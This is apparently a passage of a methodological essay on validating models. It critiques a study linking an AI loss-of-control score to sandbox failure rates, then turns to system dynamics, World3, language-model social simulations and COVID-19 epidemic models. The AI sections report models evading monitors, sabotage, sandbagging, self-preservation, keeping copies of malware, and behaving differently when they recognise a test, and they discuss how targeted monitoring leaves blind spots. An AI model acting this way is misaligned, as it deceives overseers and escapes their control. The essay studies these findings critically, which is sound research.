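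Small panels of models have already misled researchers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two safety benchmarks on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models good at one tended to be bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Huang and colleagues' result is much firmer, since even the wider interval excludes zero. It is strong evidence that the score and the failure rate are related, but it gives only a rough idea of how closely.

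### Criterion contamination and shared methods

Psychologists have long had to ask why a score and an outcome agree. Employers who select staff with a test, for example, need to know whether it predicts something they value. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991) explains that researchers check this by comparing test scores with a criterion, such as training grades or supervisors' ratings. Criterion contamination is overlap in content or method between a score and the outcome it is supposed to predict. If supervisors see new employees' test scores before rating their work, the ratings may agree with the scores even if the test measures nothing useful.

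Two measures can also agree because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a union of a trait and a method, both of which affect the result. Variation from a common method is called shared-method variance. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In an experiment on animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, while two different measures of hunger correlated at 0.48.

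Campbell and Fiske conclude that validation requires agreement between independent methods. A measure should also agree less with measures of other traits, which they call discriminant validity. They treat independence as a matter of degree, with many comparisons falling between very similar and very different methods. Agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity, while agreement between very similar ones shows only that a measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results.

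AI benchmarks have the same problem. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes gave more similar results than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The model rankings from one social bias benchmark were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

The loss-of-control score and the sandbox failures overlap in several ways:

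- **The taxonomy.** The 13 aspects define the score, and 12 of them define the scenarios (no scenario uses situational awareness). If real losses of control mostly happen in some other way, for instance because an agent misinterprets an instruction or a company switches off its own monitor, the correlation would be just as high.
- **The matching.** For the finer comparisons, each scenario's score comes from the aspects that the researchers wrote into it. They also chose the acts that count as failures so that these acts would reflect the same aspects.
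- **Evasion.** Both sabotage tasks and one of the three deception tasks already measure whether a model gets past a monitor, and a sandbox failure requires the same thing. At least one of these three tasks contributes to the scores for 12 of the 20 scenarios. This is criterion contamination in the strict sense.
- **The prompts.** Some scenarios push the model towards the risky act.

The overlap is least obvious in the prompts. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to analyse malware and then destroy it, and the risky act is to keep a copy. The scenario description attributes this act to the model's curiosity overriding its instructions. However, the published excerpt of the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) includes an instruction to keep the dangerous code. A model that keeps it is following one of two conflicting instructions, so the test cannot show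 whether it would have kept the code without being told to. Other prompts are less direct. One describes the agent as the supreme authority over the future form of intelligence, and another mentions forced shutdowns as a normal way to compete for resources.

### What could still have failed

None of these overlaps guaranteed a high correlation. The models could have refused every risky act, or the monitor could have caught them all, and the failure rates would then have been unrelated to the scores. The methods also differ despite the shared taxonomy. In 22 of the 29 tasks, including all 10 for motive, the model answers questions or takes part in a conversation, whereas in the scenarios it operates tools inside a computer system. A model's answers about power could easily have been unrelated to what it does at a command line.

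Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. Wang and colleagues found that three benchmarks of agent safety ranked the same 18 models in different orders. A shared label is therefore not enough to produce a correlation of 0.84, so Huang and colleagues did learn something from their result. For the claim that short tests predict how a model behaves in longer scenarios of the same kind, the fixed-outcome probability is far below 1. It is harder to say whether the three-factor theory explains why they do.

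### The comparisons that are missing

As with the sorting program in causal discovery, a simple rival, or baseline, can show how little a good score means. Wang and colleagues give the example of R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's work are safe or unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

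2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models did worse, although they could tell some safe records from unsafe ones and the constant answer could not.

Huang and colleagues state that capability alone cannot explain the risk, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite having similar capabilities. This comparison shows that something besides capability matters, but not how much motive and evasion add. The paper gives no correlation between failure rates and any one of the three factors alone, or a simple average of them.

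Other studies don't settle what a capability baseline would show. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and acceptance of correction. Among the 19 models with a general capability index, the more capable ones behaved better, with a correlation of 0.72. In the fictional scenarios of Wang and colleagues, which tempt models to blackmail people or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models that shrank to −0.16 among 40. If capable models tend to behave better, multiplying by *C* might weaken the prediction, in which case *M* × *E* would predict better than the full score.

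A more troublesome rival explanation is a general tendency to comply with harmful instructions. A model with this tendency would follow the prompts in the scenarios and fail often. It would also score higher on at least four of the 29 tasks, those that ask it to rewrite harmful instructions, argue another agent into a harmful act, write code that exploits software flaws and design hazardous procedures. If the tendency correlated at 0.92 with both the score and the failure rate, and nothing else connected those two, they would correlate with each other at 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85.

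There is some evidence for such a tendency. Petrova and Burden found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation across 37 behaviours in 24 models, including five of the 13 that Huang and colleagues used. A sample with fewer models than behaviours cannot firmly establish the tendency. Self-preservation was the main exception, with almost no relation to the common factor. This matters for the loss-of-control theory because self-preservation is the motive in 7 of the 20 scenarios. If the self-preservation score predicted failures in those seven better than a general measure of good behaviour did, that would support the theory in a way that the general tendency could not.

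Wang and colleagues show how to test for a rival explanation, in their case that capability accounts for the agreement between two safety measures. They ranked models by capability and by each safety measure, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with a test that uses special prompts to get past a model's refusals. The interval was 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled developers. They don't treat this as evidence of general safety, because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

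The same method could separate the loss-of-control theory from its rivals. Researchers would need a capability index and a measure of compliance with harmful requests, neither based on the 13 aspects. They could then check whether the loss-of-control score still predicts failures when both are held constant. With 13 models, the remaining correlation would have to exceed about 0.60 to be distinguishable from zero. With the 53 models that Desai and colleagues used, 0.28 would be enough.

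Several baselines would each test a different part of the theory:

| Rival predictor | Conclusion if it predicts failures as well as the full score |
|---|---|
| General capability index | Motive and evasion add little |
| Compliance with unrelated harmful requests | One general tendency may explain the result |
| Average of the three factors | The test does not support multiplying them |
| Scenario scores based on the wrong aspects | The scenario labels carry little information |

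The average belongs in the table because it usually ranks models much as the product does. The two rankings differ mainly for models with uneven factor scores. A model with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 has a higher average than one with 0.4 on all three (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower product (0.049 against 0.064). Only models with uneven scores can show whether loss of control requires all three conditions at once, which is the theory's central claim.

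A model's general tendency to comply is the same in all 20 scenarios, so it cannot explain why the model fails more often in some than in others. The score does predict some of this variation, which is the paper's best support for the details of the theory. Across the 20 scenarios, the score's correlation with the failure rate was 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7, two of the models that Huang and colleagues present as representative.

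The results from different models are not fully independent confirmations, though, because some aspects have low scores in most models. Sandbagging averages 0.18 and sabotage 0.21, so scenarios with these labels usually get low scores whichever model is running. If those scenarios also happen to be hard to fail for an unrelated reason, such as a longer series of steps, the correlation will appear in many models at once. Shuffling the aspect labels among scenarios many times and recalculating the scores would show how often random labels produce a correlation as strong. This would not rule out that the researchers unknowingly gave the harder tasks to the rarer aspects.

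Another check needs no new data. In three pairs of scenarios, both scenarios are labeled with exactly the same aspects. In one of these pairs, the agent shuts down a competing program in the first scenario and locks a rival program out of a database in the second. The theory gives a model the same score in both, so its failure rates should be similar. If they differ as much as they do between unrelated scenarios, the labels do little to predict failure rates.

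### Mitigations scored on the same cases

Huang and colleagues also used the score to choose safety measures for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. An intervention can provide better evidence than a correlation, because a theory that identifies the causes of failure should also indicate what will reduce it. They trained the model further on examples of good behaviour and reran the 400 cases:

| Safety measure | Failure rate |
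|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Training on the motive with the highest score | 0.28 |
| Training on the three motives with scores above 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Training on all five motives | 0.25 |
| Adapted monitoring only | 0.30 |
| Training on three motives and adapted monitoring | 0.22 |

Training on three motives worked as well as training on all five and did less damage to general ability. The average score on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 86.24 to 85.73 with three motives and to 83.49 with five. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of training roughly equal and averaged three runs. They also kept the training examples apart from the 400 cases, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorised answers.

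The drop in failures might still come from a general increase in caution. The three motives were self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy, which feature in 11 of the scenarios. If the theory is right about why the model fails, failures should drop much more in those 11 than in the 9 that involve curiosity or power-seeking. Readers cannot check this because the paper reports results by scenario group, not by motive. A model trained on the two low-scoring motives, or on ordinary safety examples, would also have been a useful baseline.

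Huang and colleagues adapted the monitoring by telling the monitor that this model was strongest in deception and persuasion. The failure rate fell from 0.48 to 0.37 in the scenarios about competition and from 0.22 to 0.17 in those about cooperation between agents. Nine of the ten scenarios in these two groups involve deception or persuasion, compared with only three of the ten in the other two groups. The average over all four groups fell by only 0.02, so the failure rates in the other two must have risen by about 0.08 in total.

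This pattern suggests the labels describe real differences between the scenarios, since the monitor improved where the advice applied. It also shows a drawback that the average hides. A monitor given advice about some kinds of evasion may give less attention to others, and a company that relied on this diagnosis would be worse protected if real failures took a form it doesn't cover. The advice and the scenarios use the same taxonomy, so the adapted monitor probably looks better on the 400 cases than it would against unfamiliar behaviour.

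### How independent the outcomes were

Huang and colleagues write that they link their measurements to "independent long-horizon outcomes". The outcomes are independent in that the failure rates come from separate runs and play no part in the score. The study therefore avoids data leakage, which *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging medical prediction models, defines as the accidental use of development data in an evaluation. But outcomes from new data can still rest on the same assumptions as the score. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the scenarios and the tasks are neither very similar nor very different, so "partly independent" would be more accurate.

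The paper also uses the word "prospective", which has a similar weakness. The researchers measured the scores and failure rates of the same models in one study. In a prospective test in the ordinary sense, they would record scores first and then compare them with later incidents.

The paper calls the test a proof of concept, acknowledges that contained simulations are not real losses of control and recommends more realistic simulations. It also notes that simply multiplying the factors leaves out their finer interactions. None of these limitations concerns the overlap between score and outcome, which realism alone would not remove. A realistic scenario built from the same factors would still leave out any route to loss of control that the theory overlooks. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

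Tests of risk assessment tools, where the outcomes are real, show a gap like the one between inventors' and neutral tests of data-analysis methods. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, reviewed studies of nine tools that psychiatrists and prisons use to predict who will offend. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a raised-risk rating among people who later offended divided by the odds among people who did not. The ratio was 6.22 in studies by a tool's own designers and 3.08 in independent studies. If a tool gave a raised-risk rating to half of the people who did not offend, it would give one to 86 percent of offenders at the first ratio and 75 percent at the second.

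An earlier review by designers of two of these tools found no such gap, but it reported no statistical test of the difference. Singh and colleagues had only 12 samples from designers, compared with 92 from independent researchers, and designers may just be more skilled at applying their own tools. In all these studies, though, the outcome was a record of offending that the designers had not written. Huang and colleagues designed the score, wrote the scenarios and decided which acts would count as failures, so they had more ways to influence the result unintentionally.

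## System dynamics and agent-based models

Huang and colleagues scored individual AI models. Other researchers model whole societies, and since the 1970s they have argued about when to trust a model whose creators chose its rules. System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s, describes a society as a set of quantities that influence each other through feedback loops. In an epidemic, for example, more infected people cause more infections until few people are left to infect. Agent-based models simulate many individuals, whose actions together produce the overall pattern. Modellers in both traditions can often adjust a model until its output resembles a historical curve, so they have had to decide how strongly such a resemblance supports the model.

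### Right behaviour for the right reasons

In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests of a model's structure, its behaviour and the policy advice that follows from it. They wanted to build confidence in models rather than certify them. Sterman (1983) explains in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* that, on this approach, no single test can measure validity. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* used the 17 tests as a starting point for assessing models of infrastructure.

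Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, puts the tests in order:

1. Compare each equation with what people know about the real system, without running the model.
2. Run the model under unusual conditions that would reveal a wrong structure.
3. Compare its ordinary output with observed patterns, such as trends and the length of cycles.

The order matters because system dynamics models are claims about causes. If a critic shows that an equation conflicts with a known cause, the model fails even if its output matches the data. Barlas also distrusts ordinary significance tests, partly because failing to find a difference between model and data only weakly supports the model. In *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, Sommer (1981) reviewed similar objections from Forrester's group and argued that modellers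 should still use such tests as one step among several.

A short example shows why structure needs its own tests. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups could use an AI hacking tool and 10 already do. Let *x* be the share of groups that use it, with time in years. In a recruitment model, users persuade non-users:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)

In an improvement model, groups ignore each other and adopt the tool faster as its quality *q* rises. Developers use the tool to improve the tool, up to a limit:

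d*x*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *x*) and d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)

If *q* also starts at 0.01, it stays equal to *x*, and both models produce exactly the same S-shaped curve. There are 69 users after two years, 355 after four and 803 after six. No record of user numbers, however precise, could tell the models apart, but an intervention could:

| Users after six years | Recruitment model | Improvement model |
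|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 803 | 803 |
| Police seize the tool from 90% of users in year 4 | 214 | 705 |
| Developers never improve the tool | 803 | 68 |

The recruitment model implies that police should target users, but under the improvement model, raided groups soon adopt the tool again, and slowing its development would work much better. A simulator built on either model would "validate" the other if the test compared only user numbers without any intervention.

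### Three wrong models of an artificial epidemic

In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas carried out a larger version of this exercise by simulating an epidemic, treating it as the real world and building three models of it with deliberate mistakes. In the simulation, the number of visibly ill people rose and fell about every 32 months around a rising trend. All three models reproduced this pattern well enough to pass ordinary comparisons of output.

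One model assumed that recovery brings permanent immunity, although immunity in the artificial epidemic wore off. This mistake removed the feedback loop that causes the waves, but tuning the remaining parameters, above all population growth, made the model produce waves anyway. Halving fertility revealed the mistake. The artificial epidemic's waves kept their timing and only its upward trend weakened, while the time between the model's waves grew from 35 to 60 months. Without population growth, the model produced a single rise and fall.

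Another model replaced births and deaths with a steady inflow of about 23 people a month. It passed the sensitivity test but failed when Barlas made recovery practically impossible. In the artificial epidemic, visibly ill people had no children, so their number rose sharply and then declined. In the model, the number kept growing because the inflow did not depend on who was ill. The third model contained many small simplifications instead of one large mistake, and it failed the same test.

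An artificial world suits this question, as simulated species suited the comparison of estimation methods in ecology. However, Barlas knew the mistakes in advance and could see how the "real" system behaved under conditions that nobody would normally observe. Someone modelling a real society has to predict that behaviour from theory, data or expert opinion. If the prediction comes from the same theory as the model, an extreme-condition test is circular too.

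Sometimes common sense is enough to find a problem with a model's assumptions. If human reviewers caught every harmful action, catastrophic losses should disappear, but under the assumptions of Nagaraj and Lee's theorem they would stay the same.

### World3

The best-known dispute over such models concerns *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scholars. Their model, World3, simulates population, food, industry, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In its "standard run", which assumes no major change in policy, growth continues into the 21st century and ends in collapse.

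World3 developed from an earlier model in Forrester's *World Dynamics*. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn the earlier model's relationships from data or empirical studies. Some seemed to contradict the evidence. In the model, population grows faster as living standards rise, but historical records show that growth tends to slow as countries become rich. Nordhaus also criticised the model for leaving out technical progress and the way rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce resource.

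These are structure tests of the kind system dynamicists recommend, so the modellers could not dismiss them by pointing to a good fit. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the population equation. The equation describes the effect of living standards with everything else held constant, while food, crowding and pollution all vary in the historical records. The reply is logically sound, but it shows only that the comparison was unfair and leaves the equation without direct support.

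The World3 team defended their model differently, saying that they wanted to understand the system's modes of behaviour, such as steady growth, oscillation or overshoot followed by collapse, and did not offer their graphs as exact predictions. This aim is reasonable, but it does not make the model easier to confirm. A claim that the world tends to overshoot depends on the model's feedback loops and delays, the same parts that Nordhaus criticised in Forrester's model.

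Later researchers compared World3 with data anyway. Graham Turner (2008) set three of the 1972 scenarios against records for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Most of these data did not exist when the team built the model, so this was a real test that the model could have failed. However, it tested only the growth phase, because the standard run has no collapse before 2000. A model with the same growth and no later collapse would have fitted equally well.

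Gaya Herrington (2021) extended the comparison by about two decades, using a later version of World3 and four scenarios. Of the two that fitted best, one assumes larger resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. Herrington noted that the scenarios had only begun to diverge around 2020. The data up to then therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 between collapse and mild decline.

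In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues recalibrated World3, adjusting its parameters to match recent data. The new version still produces overshoot and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. Its improved fit does not test the model, because they tuned the parameters to the same data. The recalibration shows that collapse in World3 does not depend on the exact original parameters. Because Nebel and colleagues kept the model's structure, however, their work cannot establish whether the real world contains the feedback loops that cause the collapse.

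### Many rules, one pattern

Agent-based models allow even more explanations of the same outcome, because modellers choose rules for every kind of individual. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a city can become sharply segregated even if each household has only a mild preference for neighbours like itself. Such preferences are therefore a possible cause of segregation, but banks that refuse loans in certain districts could produce a similar pattern, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone which cause was at work in a particular city.

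Ecologists including Volker Grimm and Steven Railsback developed an answer called pattern-oriented modelling. They require a model to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different levels, such as individual movements, group sizes and changes in the whole population. In the segregated city, a modeller could also check who moves, how prices change and whether the boundaries follow the banks' maps.

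Railsback and Bret Harvey (2002) used this approach to study how trout choose where to feed. They compared three rules in one simulator: maximise growth, maximise immediate survival, or maximise the chance of surviving and growing to maturity. Only the last reproduced all six patterns that biologists had observed in real trout. Although the researchers used their own simulator, the patterns came from outside it, and two of the three rules failed to reproduce them all.

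Testing a model against extra patterns can rule out many more wrong sets of rules. Suppose 1,000 wrong sets each have a 30 percent chance of reproducing any given pattern. Testing against one pattern leaves about 300 of them. Testing against five leaves two or three, provided that success on one pattern does not make success on another more likely. If all five patterns are consequences of a single feature, about 300 wrong sets remain. A modeller should also leave out any pattern that the rules directly impose, since every version of the model will reproduce it.

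### Simulated people who have read the literature

Large language models have revived agent-based modelling by replacing hand-written rules with agents that converse and plan. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers check such simulations. A database search in March 2025 returned 209 papers, and they followed up the references of the relevant ones. They kept studies in which several language-model agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. This left 35 papers, which a single person classified by type of validation:

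| Type of validation | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Data from humans | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

The counts for the main methods add up to 41 because some of the 35 studies used more than one. Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective assessments, such as whether a conversation seemed believable. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But the comparison often didn't address the study's question. For example, showing that simulated posts read like real ones does little to validate a study of how a social media algorithm affects users.

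Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make validation harder. Nobody can trace why a language model gives a particular answer, and the answer can change from run to run. The agents may also act out stereotypes of the groups they represent, and they can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. That last problem is serious for AI risk models, which often concern unprecedented events.

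Training data are also a new source of circularity. Language models are trained on social science literature, so when simulated users form echo chambers, the cause may be their interactions or the many papers on echo chambers in the training data. Comparison with well-known patterns, the most common main validation method in the review, is the most exposed to this problem. Some studies add further circularity by asking a language model to judge whether the simulated behaviour is realistic.

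Repeated runs would at least show whether a result is stable, but most of the studies relied on one. Cost is part of the explanation. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation with 100 agents cost $5 with a cheap model in mid-2025 and $100 with a better one. Varying two parameters takes 1,000 runs in their example, which comes to $5,000 or $100,000. (They give the higher figure as half a million dollars, but their own prices do not add up to that.)

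### Checking the agents before the society

In a newer benchmark, *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) test the agents one at a time. They asked nine language models to answer questions as particular people would, then compared their answers with human answers from twenty sources. Most tasks included up to 512 people. Eleven tests cover how stable the answers are, how they relate to one another, and how well they match human populations and experiments.

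No model was best at everything. On one personality questionnaire, people gave the same answer to a repeated question about 73 percent of the time. The models did so 54 to 99 percent of the time, and seven of the nine were more consistent than people. In another task, people and models said how strongly they would believe a claim as the share of scientists who agreed with it rose. Belief dropped at least once in about 48 percent of the human response sequences and in none of the models' sequences.

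The models also had difficulty predicting the effect of a change. In one experiment, changing who made a political argument shifted people's ratings by an average of 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average errors in predicting these shifts ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points, so the largest was about twice the average effect. Anyone who uses simulated people to choose between policies needs this kind of prediction, and a good match on average opinions does not guarantee it.

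Chidichimo and colleagues included a baseline that uses no language model and draws each answer separately from the frequencies in the human data. On a large personality survey it matched those frequencies closely, but its correlations between personality traits were wrong by 0.17 on average. A similar program that kept the links between answers reduced this error to 0.04. Matching the answer frequencies is therefore almost no evidence that the simulated people have realistic combinations of traits.

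All four authors are affiliated with Artificial Societies, the organisation that gives the benchmark its name, but they report many failures, so bias towards simulated respondents is not an obvious concern. A more important limit is that the human data are public, and the results would be too favourable if the models saw them in training, which they may have. The simulated respondents also never interact, so passing all eleven tests would be evidence that individual agents behave realistically, but a simulated society could still have the wrong connections between them.

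### A simulated market for AI insurance

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply language-model agents directly to AI risk. They simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, deciding whether each firm buys AI services and insurance. They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without. Insurance raised the final share of firms using AI from 75 to 84 percent and reduced the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33.

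Yuan and colleagues' validation has two parts. The first checks whether mechanisms from economic theory appear in the simulation's records. To test "bounded attention", for example, they check whether firms consider fewer than all four AI vendors. Every firm saw exactly three in every decision, because the program shows them no more than three. All contract renewals took place when a contract expired, as the program requires. Yuan and colleagues accurately describe these checks as audits of conformance, which makes them verification rather than validation.

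The model could more easily have failed other checks. When a firm renewed an expired contract, it stayed with its previous vendor about 95 percent of the time, although the program gave that vendor no priority. Firms also rated AI adoption slightly higher when more of their neighbours used it. The second result is less informative, because the language model receives an adoption threshold that the program generally lowers as more neighbours adopt.

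The second part compares the market's development with known patterns. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve much more closely than a straight line, digital industries adopted AI earlier, and large firms tended to use it more than small ones. These checks use outside knowledge, but they mostly test only the direction of an effect. Yuan and colleagues do not compare the speed of adoption or the number of bankruptcies with records of real firms. As the hacking-tool example shows, very different structures can produce an S-shaped curve, and a language model may well have learned about such curves from textbooks.

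They also count the higher adoption with insurance as a validation result, although it is the main effect they set out to study. The program's rules make this result more likely. The language model gives each firm a readiness score between 0 and 1, and the firm can adopt AI only if the score clears a threshold. Insurance lowers that threshold directly and makes neighbours' adoption count for more. For a firm halfway through the simulation, with half of its neighbours using AI and 45 percent insured, the threshold by the published formula is about 0.03 lower than in a market without insurance.

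The size of the adoption effect still depends on the language model's scores and the firms' finances, so the rule may explain only part of it. Rerunning the comparison without the insurance terms in the threshold would show how much. Yuan and colleagues instead varied seven groups of settings, such as the price of insurance and the severity of losses. Insurance increased adoption by 4 to 13 percentage points across the 14 variations, but all of them kept the rule.

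The bankruptcy result was less predetermined, since firms pay premiums as well as receive compensation. Yuan and colleagues also ran the insured market with hand-written decision rules in place of the language model. In that version, 41 percent of firms ended up with insurance, compared with 82 percent with the language model. An average of 4.67 firms went bankrupt, slightly more than the 4.33 in the language-model market without insurance. They treat the difference between the two insured markets as a sign of what the language model adds. It also means that the benefit of offering insurance depends heavily on how firms make decisions, and the study does not show which version behaves more like real firms.

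The accidents have a better basis because they come from the behaviour of an AI agent, which Yuan and colleagues did not write. The agent carried out 68,058 office tasks in a sandbox, such as updating records and deleting old files, and an automatic checker found 5,796 incidents. However, Yuan and colleagues chose the mix of easy and difficult tasks. They also set the cost of each kind of mistake, which before further adjustments ranged from $300 for an incomplete task to $12,000 for destroying files. The sandbox can therefore provide evidence about which mistakes this agent makes, but not about what they would cost a real firm.

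Yuan and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and list several omissions. Insurers pay valid claims immediately, before the program checks whether a firm is bankrupt, and insured firms never become careless. The simulation also has no shock that hits all customers of one AI vendor at once, whereas Nagaraj and Lee assumed that agents sharing a model often fail together. An insurer can pool losses that strike firms separately, but a shared failure could exhaust its capital when most customers need it.

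## Epidemic models

Yuan and colleagues wrote a rule into their simulated market that helped to produce its main result. Critics made a similar charge against one of the most influential studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, although it used data on real deaths. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues examined 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths, but they could identify a separate effect only for lockdown.

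### A model in which only governments could slow the virus

The central quantity in the study is the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Because most infections went untested in early 2020, Flaxman and colleagues worked backwards from deaths. Their model calculates infections from *R* and from earlier infections:

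infections on day *t* = *R*ₜ × Σ *g*(*k*) × (infections on day *t* − *k*)

Here *g*(*k*) is the share of onward infections that happen *k* days after a person catches the virus. In the model, a fixed share of infected people die, typically some weeks later. The program looks for values of *R* that reproduce the recorded deaths.

Death counts are too noisy to estimate a separate *R* for every day, so modellers have to restrict how it can change. Flaxman and colleagues let *R* change only on days when a government measure began, such as a school closure, a ban on public events or a lockdown. They also assumed that each measure reduced *R* by the same proportion in every country, except that the effect of each country's last measure could vary. They estimated that *R* fell from 3.8 to 0.66 on average, and that lockdown alone reduced it by 81 percent.

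The data could have contradicted part of this. If deaths had kept growing at the original rate, the model would have estimated that the measures had little effect. But once *R* fell, the model could attribute the fall only to government measures. If frightened people had stayed at home a week before a lockdown, the model would have attributed the effect to the measures nearest in time. The result therefore has a fixed-outcome probability close to 1 when used as evidence that governments caused the fall.

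The estimate of deaths prevented depends even more on this assumption, because Flaxman and colleagues compared the actual epidemic with one in which *R* stayed at its starting value. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when a lockdown brings *R* down to 0.7. Over the next five rounds of infection, about 1,900 more people catch the virus. If *R* would have stayed at 3.8 without the lockdown, about 1.07 million people would have caught it, and the lockdown prevented nearly all of those infections. If people's own caution would have lowered *R* to 1.5, the lockdown prevented only about 17,800 infections, even though the recorded deaths would be the same in both cases.

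Flaxman and colleagues call the comparison "illustrative only". They acknowledge that people would have changed their behaviour without orders, which makes the estimate too high, and that overwhelmed hospitals would have had the opposite effect. The number was sometimes repeated without these caveats. *The coronavirus response* cites a report that the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

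### What the critics found

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary also titled *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, accused the study of circular logic. They also argued that the British lockdown of 23 March had no visible effect. Since a typical fatal infection lasts about 23 days, they reasoned that an effect should have appeared as a break in the growth of deaths around 15 April. But the daily growth factor had already fallen from 1.54 to 0.97 by then, and continued to decline smoothly.

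The charge of circularity is sound, but the missing break in deaths is weak evidence because the time from infection to death varies so much. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) uses a distribution in which 90 percent of fatal infections last between 11 and 51 days. If infections grew by 25 percent a day until a lockdown and then immediately started to shrink by 5 percent a day, deaths would still be growing by almost 20 percent a day 10 days after the lockdown, by 10 percent after 15 days and by 4 percent after 20, with no break on day 23.

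Kuhbandner and Homburg make a better argument when they point out that the growth of deaths was already slowing in mid-March, too early for the lockdown to be the cause. This suggests that transmission had begun to fall before the lockdown, although a similar pattern could have appeared if hospitals missed many early deaths and recorded later ones more completely. A shortage of people left to infect is a less likely explanation. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 5.1 percent of the British population had caught the virus by early May, which would lower *R* by only about 5 percent in a model that treats everyone alike.

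Another weakness appeared in Sweden, where the epidemic declined without a full lockdown. In the model, Sweden's ban on public events reduced *R* by 71 percent, while the same measure reduced it by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. The estimates could differ this much because the ban was Sweden's last measure and so had its own adjustable effect. When critics reran the published code with a different measure defined as Sweden's last, that measure accounted for most of the reduction instead. The estimates therefore depended heavily on the order of the measures, which governments had introduced within days of each other.

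Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, compared the model with another that the same Imperial College team had developed for the United States. In this second model, *R* follows Google's data on how much people move around, plus a random component that changes weekly. The two models fitted the recorded deaths about equally well by eye but gave very different values of *R*:

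| Country | Original model, day before lockdown | Original model, at lockdown | Mobility model, at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the mobility model, *R* was already below 1 when lockdown began in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were "grossly exaggerated". They also accused the Imperial team of selective reporting, because it had been using both models before it published the study.

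Their own conclusion goes too far in the other direction. People move around less when a government orders them to stay at home, so the mobility model cannot separate obedience from voluntary caution. A third model, which included both mobility and government measures, showed no clear effect of lockdown in data up to 5 May but a clear one in data up to 12 July. The comparison's firmest result is that the data on deaths did not determine which account was right. As with the two models of hacking tools, models that assumed different causes and led to different advice could fit the same curve well.

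### How the Imperial team answered

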